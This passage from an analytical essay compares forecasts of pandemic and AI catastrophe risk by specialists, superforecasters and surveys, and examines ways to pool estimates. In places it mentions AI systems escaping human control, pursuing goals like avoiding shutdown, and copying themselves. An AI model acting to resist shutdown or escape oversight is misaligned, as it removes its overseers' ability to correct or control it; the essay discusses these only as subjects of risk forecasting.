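Memory is also selective. People who bought masks in February 2020 will remember it and may write about it, but equally well-read people who expected the outbreak to die out have little reason to mention it. If 1,000 commentators each had a 5% chance of warning about any new outbreak, about 50 of them would have warned early about COVID-19 without any special knowledge.

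False alarms matter as much as correct warnings. Suppose 1 in 20 worrying outbreaks becomes a pandemic, and a group of generalists raises the alarm over 60% of those that do and 20% of those that don't. Their alarm triples the odds of a pandemic from 1:19 to 3:19, or a probability of about 14%. That would be useful, but about six in seven of their alarms would be false. To find the real percentages, someone would have to collect everything the group wrote about earlier outbreaks, such as Ebola and Zika, including the posts that nobody quotes any more.

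In early February, a 10% chance of a severe pandemic was enough to justify modest precautions, and generalists, who are used to thinking in probabilities, may have been readier to act on it than people waiting for proof. That would be an advantage in making decisions, but it wouldn't show that their 10% estimate was more accurate than a virologist's.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

The XPT left pathogens out of its main questions because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The superforecasters gave their estimates in a single survey afterwards, without the months of argument that the main questions received. The table lists the medians Hadshar reports, Ord's estimates, and the answers from the 2008 conference, which *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* gives in full. In the conference answers, "catastrophe" means more than a billion deaths. Ord's figures are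 for existential catastrophe over a hundred years.

| | Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2008 conference, by 2100 | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic: catastrophe | 1% | 5% | – |
| Engineered pandemic: catastrophe | 0.8% | 10% | – |
| Natural pandemic: extinction | 0.0018% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic: extinction | 0.01% | 2% | 3.3% |

Ord and the superforecasters are fairly close on natural pandemics, which have a long historical record. His estimate is about six times theirs, and his broader definition could explain some of the difference. They are very far apart on engineered pandemics, which have no such record, with his estimate 330 times theirs.

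The superforecasters' 1% for a natural catastrophe is lower than past frequency suggests. A disease that killed a tenth of humanity over two years would kill 50 people per thousand a year, about nine times the rate of the 1918 influenza. Extending Marani's curve at the present rate of new epidemics gives about one such outbreak every 1,900 years, or a 4% chance by 2100. The superforecasters may have discounted the older record because of modern medicine, which seems reasonable. The infectious disease specialists Manheim interviewed were at first even more sceptical about natural pandemics on that scale.

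For engineered pandemics, the superforecasters and the people at the conference disagreed roughly equally about how likely a catastrophe is and how likely it would be to cause human extinction. The conference's estimate for catastrophe was 12 times as high as the superforecasters'. Dividing the conference's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a 20% chance that an engineered catastrophe would cause extinction, compared with about 1% for the superforecasters. A specialist could help with this second question, since the answer depends partly on whether a disease could reach isolated communities and overcome every treatment and natural resistance. Justifying Ord's 3.3% requires arguments about both this question and the likelihood of an attack or accident.

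### Biological risk after AI

Only 12 specialists in biological risks took part in the XPT. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a larger study on whether AI would make human-caused epidemics more likely, with 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. It covered epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, a far lower threshold than the XPT used for catastrophes.

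The median specialist put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those annual risks amount to a 3% and a 14% chance. The specialists thought safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the annual risk back down to 0.4%. The superforecasters' estimates were fairly similar, without the wide gap between the groups seen on AI and nuclear war. One reason may be that the question concerned a smaller disaster in the near future and specified how it would happen.

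Both groups were badly wrong about when AI would reach that level. Most participants expected it after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. By the specialists' own reasoning, the relevant figure then rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless the safeguards were in place. The fivefold increase is itself uncertain, because a model that matches virologists on a test may not enable someone to cause an epidemic. Nobody can check the increase against past epidemics, since none began with help from an AI model.

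The agreement between the groups is therefore only weak evidence that they are right. They also agreed about the date, and averaging their answers would have produced a date just as late. Most of the specialists had studied biology or security, but the date depended on progress in AI.

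## Who is the specialist on AI risk?

AI risk has no obvious specialist in the way that viruses have virologists, because no profession studies every stage of an AI catastrophe. For AI to kill a tenth of humanity, someone would have to build a system capable of it, people would have to lose control of that system or use it to do harm, and governments and companies would have to fail to stop the damage in time. An expert on one of these stages may know almost nothing about the others.

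### Capability, control and response

Five groups have some claim to be the specialists. The table shows roughly what each knows.

| | What AI can do | Whether people can control it | How society would respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How current systems learn and where they fail | Little, unless they study it | Little |
| Safety researchers | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | How current models misbehave in tests | Some, mostly about AI companies |
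| Company leaders | Results from unreleased models | What their own staff find | Their own plans, and a guess at their rivals' |
| Economists | Little at first hand | Little | How fast firms adopt technology, and how workers adjust |
| Existential-risk analysts | Mostly second-hand | Arguments about systems that nobody has built | Comparisons with other threats |

An expert's field makes little difference to their forecasts of AI capability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, in which the institute behind the XPT regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the first three surveys, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce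 about 20.

Views on control differ much more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.29 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry staff. Most participants also knew little about research on control, and the least worried knew the least. For example, 63% of all participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown.

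That could mean that learning about control gives people good reason to worry, or that worried people choose to read about it. The sample is also weak, because only one in ten people replied and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. They also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so each side has a gap in its knowledge.

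Researchers get quick feedback on capability because they can test a new model within days. Experiments with current models give them some feedback on control, but none on whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves. Nobody has had a chance to become skilled at judging that question, by Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise.

### Money, careers and reputations

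Company leaders have the most money at stake, which could bias their risk estimates up or down. Warning that AI might end civilisation makes the product look powerful to investors, but it also invites regulation. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both kept building AI, perhaps because they expected their rivals to build it anyway.

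*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development. They include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The request goes somewhat against the signatories' interests because a slowdown could cost them money, though one that bound every company would at least protect each from being overtaken. The statement mentions a "real risk" of losing control but gives no probability.

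Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior colleagues choose calmer words for the press. His resignation is good evidence that he means it but much weaker evidence that he is right, because people learn about AI's capabilities from pretraining research, not about how to control it.

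Well-known safety researchers then gave their own warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so he has as good a claim as anyone to know about control. But he says his estimate isn't precise. He bases it on the view that several basic disputes about AI are open and will probably stay open until it is too late to change course, and someone who shared that view could choose 5% instead.

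The careers of safety researchers and existential-risk analysts depend on the danger being real, while those of many machine-learning researchers depend on AI being welcome. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) advises scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology they are assessing. Applied consistently, this advice would leave almost nobody to ask. Superforecasters probably have the least at stake, but their reputation rests on a method that starts from precedent, and AI has few precedents.

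Neither interests nor eminence fully explains the disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 10% to 20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. Hinton and LeCun also both spent years at large technology companies, Hinton at Google and LeCun at Meta. The three may have had different outcomes in mind, since "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power, but different definitions could hardly explain a gap of a thousandfold or more.

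### What thousands of AI authors said

One can ask the whole field instead of choosing among famous individuals. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That was 15% of the working email addresses they wrote to, according to AI Impacts, which ran the survey. They asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. In the first three rows of the table, "extinction" includes a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

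| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Will advances in AI cause extinction? | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause extinction? | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will advances in AI cause extinction within 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |
| If AI outperforms people at every task, will the long-run result be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 5% | 9% |

The median for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction caused by AI in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more likely. Nobody saw more than one of the first three questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

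Wording affected the dates even more. Grace and colleagues asked some people when AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the forecast was 17 years. They asked others how likely this was by certain fixed years, and those answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast was 2116, as DailyAI notes, even though a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job.

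The forecasts were also unstable. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT came out, the expected dates moved 13 to 48 years closer, depending on the question. The estimates of extinction risk hardly changed, and the medians stayed at 5% and 10% for the two questions asked in both years. If researchers had based these estimates on how soon powerful AI would arrive, they would probably have moved too.

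Forecasts of near-term progress were more accurate in an earlier round. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that their forecasts had been about right overall.

O'Donovan's team thinks Grace's survey asks the wrong thing, because it treats researchers as though their work gave them special knowledge of the future. The team's own survey, which 4,260 researchers completed in the summer of 2024, asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named an existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

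Those answers are compatible with Grace's medians. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks misinformation is certain may well name misinformation as her main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that publishing machine learning papers doesn't qualify anyone to forecast extinction, but asking people for a single worry can't show how likely they think extinction is. Only about 4% of the researchers they invited were in the final sample, so their survey is at least as vulnerable as Grace's to bias from who chose to answer.

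Researchers may have grown more cautious since 2023. In Grace's survey that year, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

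### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

To find out why people disagree about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain specialists. Because the institute chose participants for their views, the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how far specialists and superforecasters disagree in general.

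For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's estimates for 2100.

Over the course of the project, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

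They didn't disagree about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about four other things:

- how long AI would take to get far beyond human ability in every field that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
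- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

Machine-learning researchers have some special knowledge of how fast AI improves. They have much less special knowledge about whether a machine could kill everyone or how governments would react, so the sceptics could reasonably decline to defer to them on those questions.

Timing accounts for much of the gap. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and widened the question to include large falls in population and very low well-being, the median probability was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The wider question explains part of this agreement, since a sceptic can expect AI to make many people miserable without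 expecting it to kill everyone.

The groups also started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. One reader discussing the results noted that the concerned group had summarised its own position by saying that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". So each group thought the other's scenario depended on many conditions.

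The estimate depends heavily on whether extinction is assumed to require several failures or survival is assumed to require several successes. If extinction requires five separate failures, each with a 25% chance, its probability is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. If survival requires five separate successes, each with a 95% chance, its probability is 0.95^5, or about 77%, which leaves about a 23% chance of disaster. These inputs are invented, but none sounds unreasonable, and the results are close to the two groups' starting estimates.

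Another reader suspected bias, mostly among AI safety researchers, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That is a fair reason to discount the concerned group's confidence somewhat, but it doesn't establish how much to discount it or support a figure as low as 0.12%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But participants expected that resolving even a top crux would close only about a twentieth of the gap. The sceptics cared more about such demonstrations than about theory. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, which suggests that some of the disagreement reflects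 the communities they belong to as much as the arguments.

### Four forecasts that came true

The XPT's resolved questions allow a more direct comparison on AI progress. Four of them were about results that AI systems did achieve: a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scores on three benchmarks, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group gave to these results.

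| | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results were not independent, because AI in general improved faster than people expected and all four scores rose with it. If they had been independent, we could multiply the ratios, which gives about 65. Someone who at first thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress would then be 98% sure it was the specialists. If we instead treat the results as a single bet on the pace of AI, we can compare the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%. Their ratio is about 2.5, which would make her only 72% sure. The right ratio is somewhere between 2.5 and 65, and probably much nearer 2.5.

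We can't tell from either ratio how much more to trust the specialists about extinction. The benchmarks tested forecasts of capability, and the sceptics in the 2023 project already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. If they thought a catastrophe required powerful AI, becoming certain it would arrive would raise their estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%. An earlier arrival might matter more, since it would leave more years for something to go wrong before 2100. But the sceptics would still expect people to keep control, and a mathematics score doesn't test whether they will.

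The most and least worried people in the XPT made similar short-range forecasts, so a specialist who was right about MATH may have been on either side of the dispute about extinction. Even the specialists gave three of the four results a chance of 25% or less. They were less wrong than the superforecasters, but this doesn't show that they understood where AI was going.

Even someone who ignored all this and applied the ratios to extinction would not change her estimate very much. Equal weight on the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would give her an estimate of 1.7%. A ratio of 2.5 would raise it to about 2.3%, and a ratio of 65 to about 3%.

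### Eighteen months of being too slow

The pattern continued after the XPT. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. Todd, a writer, had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

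| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
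| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that publishing in AI makes someone good at forecasting it. The researchers' median forecast was about 30 years, and the result came after 21 months. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

His comparison has weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to count, some of his own were not formal predictions, and most of the questions concern how fast AI improves. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Similarly, an analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people in an earlier forecasting tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic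 measures. Someone who corrects for the first error by assuming that everything about AI will go faster than forecast may be wrong about the rest.

Not every group underestimated progress on benchmarks, either. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent to one survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the best result was 40.7%. The survey was also close on most other benchmarks, though 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Todd forecast only 32% on FrontierMath for a year later, and most LEAP panellists' forecasts were lower still, so even forecasts for a single benchmark depended heavily on who was asked.

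Company leaders do best in Todd's comparison, but that is a poor reason to adopt Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. Leaders see models before anyone else and decide what to build next, which helps them forecast the following year. They have no comparable advantage in judging whether people would keep control of a much more capable system.

### The expert panel in 2026

LEAP asked about catastrophe directly in its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

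| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' median for 2100 was 5% with no assumption about the pace of progress. If we ignore scenarios in between, this implies a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, because 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% is 5%. Someone now 80% sure of rapid progress, perhaps because of results like those Todd collected, would get 8.4% from the same conditional estimates. She could therefore accept the panel's estimates of the danger at each pace and still reject its overall figure as out of date.

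In the rapid scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. Few people on the panel could claim to have studied that political question.

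The survey also covered lesser harms:

- The experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.
- Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.
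- If progress is rapid, the experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.
- They expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. The figure for 2025 was nearly $21 billion.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the question about restrictions because the models had already been released. So a forecaster could have correctly predicted that governments would soon intervene and still received no credit.

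The panel made these judgments quickly. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys, whereas participants in the 2023 project spent weeks on one subject. But those participants barely changed their views, so it is unclear whether more time would have changed the panel's figures much.

### Have the groups converged?

Experts and superforecasters now largely agree on the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from the same people about nine months later. Both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters moved more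 than the experts did, whereas those in the XPT hardly moved.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. For AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030.

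The evidence on catastrophe is much thinner. LEAP's 5% for 2100 is closer to the superforecasters' 2.13% than the XPT specialists' 12% was, but a change in who answered could explain the whole drop. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, while the XPT's figure came only from AI specialists. The institute's account of the ninth survey gives the superforecasters' forecast for the smaller AI disaster but only the experts' medians for a catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the two groups has closed.

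The 2023 project gives some reason to expect that it hasn't. Its sceptics agreed with the concerned group that powerful AI was coming, but still gave a probability 167 times lower. The superforecasters' new dates are for the arrival of powerful AI, and someone can move those forward by decades without changing her mind about whether people would survive it.

Whether the smaller disaster happens by 2031 also won't do much to show which group forecasts better. Both groups think that if it happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by their overall estimates gives about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

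## Combining the estimates, or declining to use them

A minister who wants one figure for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 has at least two to choose from, the XPT specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. She may have no good reason to discard either. She can average them, weight them by a test of skill, or split the question into parts and ask different people about each. She can also decide that no such number should guide policy.

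### Two ways to average

The simplest rule for pooling is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which for 3% and 0.38% is 1.7%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 3% becomes 0.0309 and 0.38% becomes 0.0038. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of 0.0109, or a probability of 1.1%.

The two rules diverge further as the disagreement grows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the concerned participants ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of those figures is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. The table shows how changing the weights also affects the result.

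| Weight on the concerned group | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15% | 6.2% |

With the arithmetic mean, reaching 1.7% would require cutting the concerned group's weight from 50% to 8%. The choice of formula can therefore have the same effect as almost ignoring one side.

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one group is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks both groups are reading much the same evidence, with errors in both directions. It also satisfies external Bayesianity, meaning that if everyone learns the same new fact, pooling before updating gives the same answer as pooling after.

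If evidence multiplies everyone's odds of a catastrophe by ten, the geometric mean of odds rises from 1.7% to 15%, whether the minister pools the estimates before or after updating them. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 53% and updating first gives 36%. The two results match if the minister also gives more weight to the concerned group because the evidence was less surprising on their view, but people who average survey answers rarely adjust the weights.

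The geometric mean has a weakness too, since one very low answer can outweigh all the others. If three experts say 10% and a fourth says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is 7.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.11%. Hardly anyone can have good enough evidence about AI to justify one in a billion, so that answer shouldn't have so much influence.

Both rules produce a number between the experts' own answers, but some rules produce one outside that range. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) imagines two experts who put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Logarithmic pooling, which here amounts to the geometric mean of odds, would give 17%. But if the experts have independent evidence, Bayes' theorem gives 4.2%. That calculation starts from even odds, so each expert appears to have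 found evidence against a catastrophe. If both had started from 1%, each would have found strong evidence for it, and their answers would combine to 81%.

A probability alone doesn't show what prior an expert started with or how much of her evidence the other experts have also seen. Since experts on AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, averaging their estimates is probably safer than combining them as if each rested on independent evidence.

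### Testing the experts first

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are much better than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that weights experts by their measured performance. He called it the classical model because it borrows from classical statistical tests. Analysts have applied it to reactor accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets.

Each expert answers questions about quantities by giving three figures: a low one, a median and a high one. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Around ten of the questions are test questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into her four intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With N test questions, let pᵢ be these proportions and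 sᵢ the proportions that actually occur. The organisers calculate

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the proportions diverge. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by luck. The table gives the scores for ten test questions, if the true answers otherwise fall as evenly as possible on both sides of the medians.

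| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so a separate information score rewards narrow ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if their calibration score is below a chosen cutoff. Often only a few experts have a weight above zero. The organisers then take a weighted arithmetic mean of those experts' probability curves.

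In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the method. They set the weights using most of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Its ranges were about twice as informative, though somewhat less well calibrated. Cooke was evaluating his own method, and Robert Clemen had earlier found no clear advantage in a smaller set of studies. Still, the result is decent evidence that testing experts is worthwhile.

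Test questions about human extinction are hard to write because there are no past cases to ask about. A volcanologist, by contrast, can answer questions about past eruptions that resemble the one she is asked to forecast. Organisers could ask about AI benchmarks or spending on computer chips instead, but those questions would test knowledge of AI progress, which sceptics and worriers largely agree on. Ten questions that ask for 90% ranges also can't show whether someone's 1% estimate should be 0.01%.

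The weights would depend heavily on which questions were used to set them. Weights based on all of the XPT's first 38 resolved questions would be nearly equal, and the pooled estimate would stay close to 1.7%. Using only the AI questions would give the specialists more weight, and using only the green technology questions would give the superforecasters more. People who already trust one group could therefore choose questions that move the pooled estimate towards that group's.

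### One link at a time

Decomposition splits a chain of events into steps and has whoever knows each step best estimate its probability, so nobody has to be an expert on the whole catastrophe. The probabilities in this example are invented, though the first is close to what both groups said about a similar question in the 2023 project.

| Link, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Whom to ask | Probability |
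|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at nearly all work by 2100 | Machine-learning researchers and forecasters | 90% |
| People lose control of it | Safety researchers | 10% |
| Nobody stops it before it causes extinction | Specialists in security, disease and government | 20% |

Multiplying the three gives 1.8%. If each of the last two figures could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be from 0.2% to 16%. Two independent errors of that size will often partly cancel, and their typical combined effect is a factor of about 4.7 (3 to the power √2). But if one person's pessimism influences both figures, the errors won't cancel and the factor is nine. Asking different people about each link therefore makes errors more likely to cancel, and it also draws on more knowledge. The smoke estimates in the nuclear winter debate had the same problem, because they multiplied four uncertain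 numbers together.

Decomposition can be useful even if nobody trusts the final estimate. In the example, learning for certain that AI will surpass people would raise it only from 1.8% to 2%, while a better estimate of the second or third link could change it severalfold, so research money should go to those links.

The method requires each person to assume that the earlier links have happened, which is hard to do sincerely for an event they consider absurd. The safety researcher may count society's response as a reason people would keep control, and the next specialist may count it again. The chain also covers only one route to extinction, so someone who also wants to cover deliberate misuse has to build another chain and add its result.

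When the links in a chain are very uncertain, forecasters also have to choose which summary to report. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates, models the risk from out-of-control AI as a series of conditional probabilities and gets a best estimate of about 1.6%. Bates warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%.

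Suppose a chain has two links, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 50%. The product is then 0.01% a quarter of the time, 0.5% half the time and 25% a quarter of the time, so the median is 0.5% and the mean is 6.5%. Bates is right that the mean describes the typical case poorly. But a government deciding how much to spend should use the mean, because most of the expected harm comes from the quarter of cases where the risk is 25%.

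### Separating ignorance from chance

Lohn thinks part of the trouble comes from asking only for probabilities. He describes a die with a star on one side, blanks on two, and three sides that nobody has seen. Someone might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one, but only one side in six definitely has a star, and as many as four could. In the theory he draws on, 1/6 is the "belief" in a star, 4/6 is its "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

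A probability of 25% for an AI catastrophe could similarly reflect strong evidence both ways, with a belief and a plausibility of 25%, or almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project, who started at 0.1% and 25%, could have had the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against it.

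Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These are good questions and easy to ask, but the resulting numbers are less helpful. Almost any novel disaster is highly plausible in this sense, because nobody has evidence against it. Lohn concedes that experts have had less practice giving such figures than giving probabilities, and that different rules for combining the figures can produce strange results.

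### The case against using any number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using such forecasts, though not to the forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's number isn't a reason unless she can justify it.

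They think there are only three ways to justify one:

- Past cases. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.
- A reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones happen. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and government.
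- The forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

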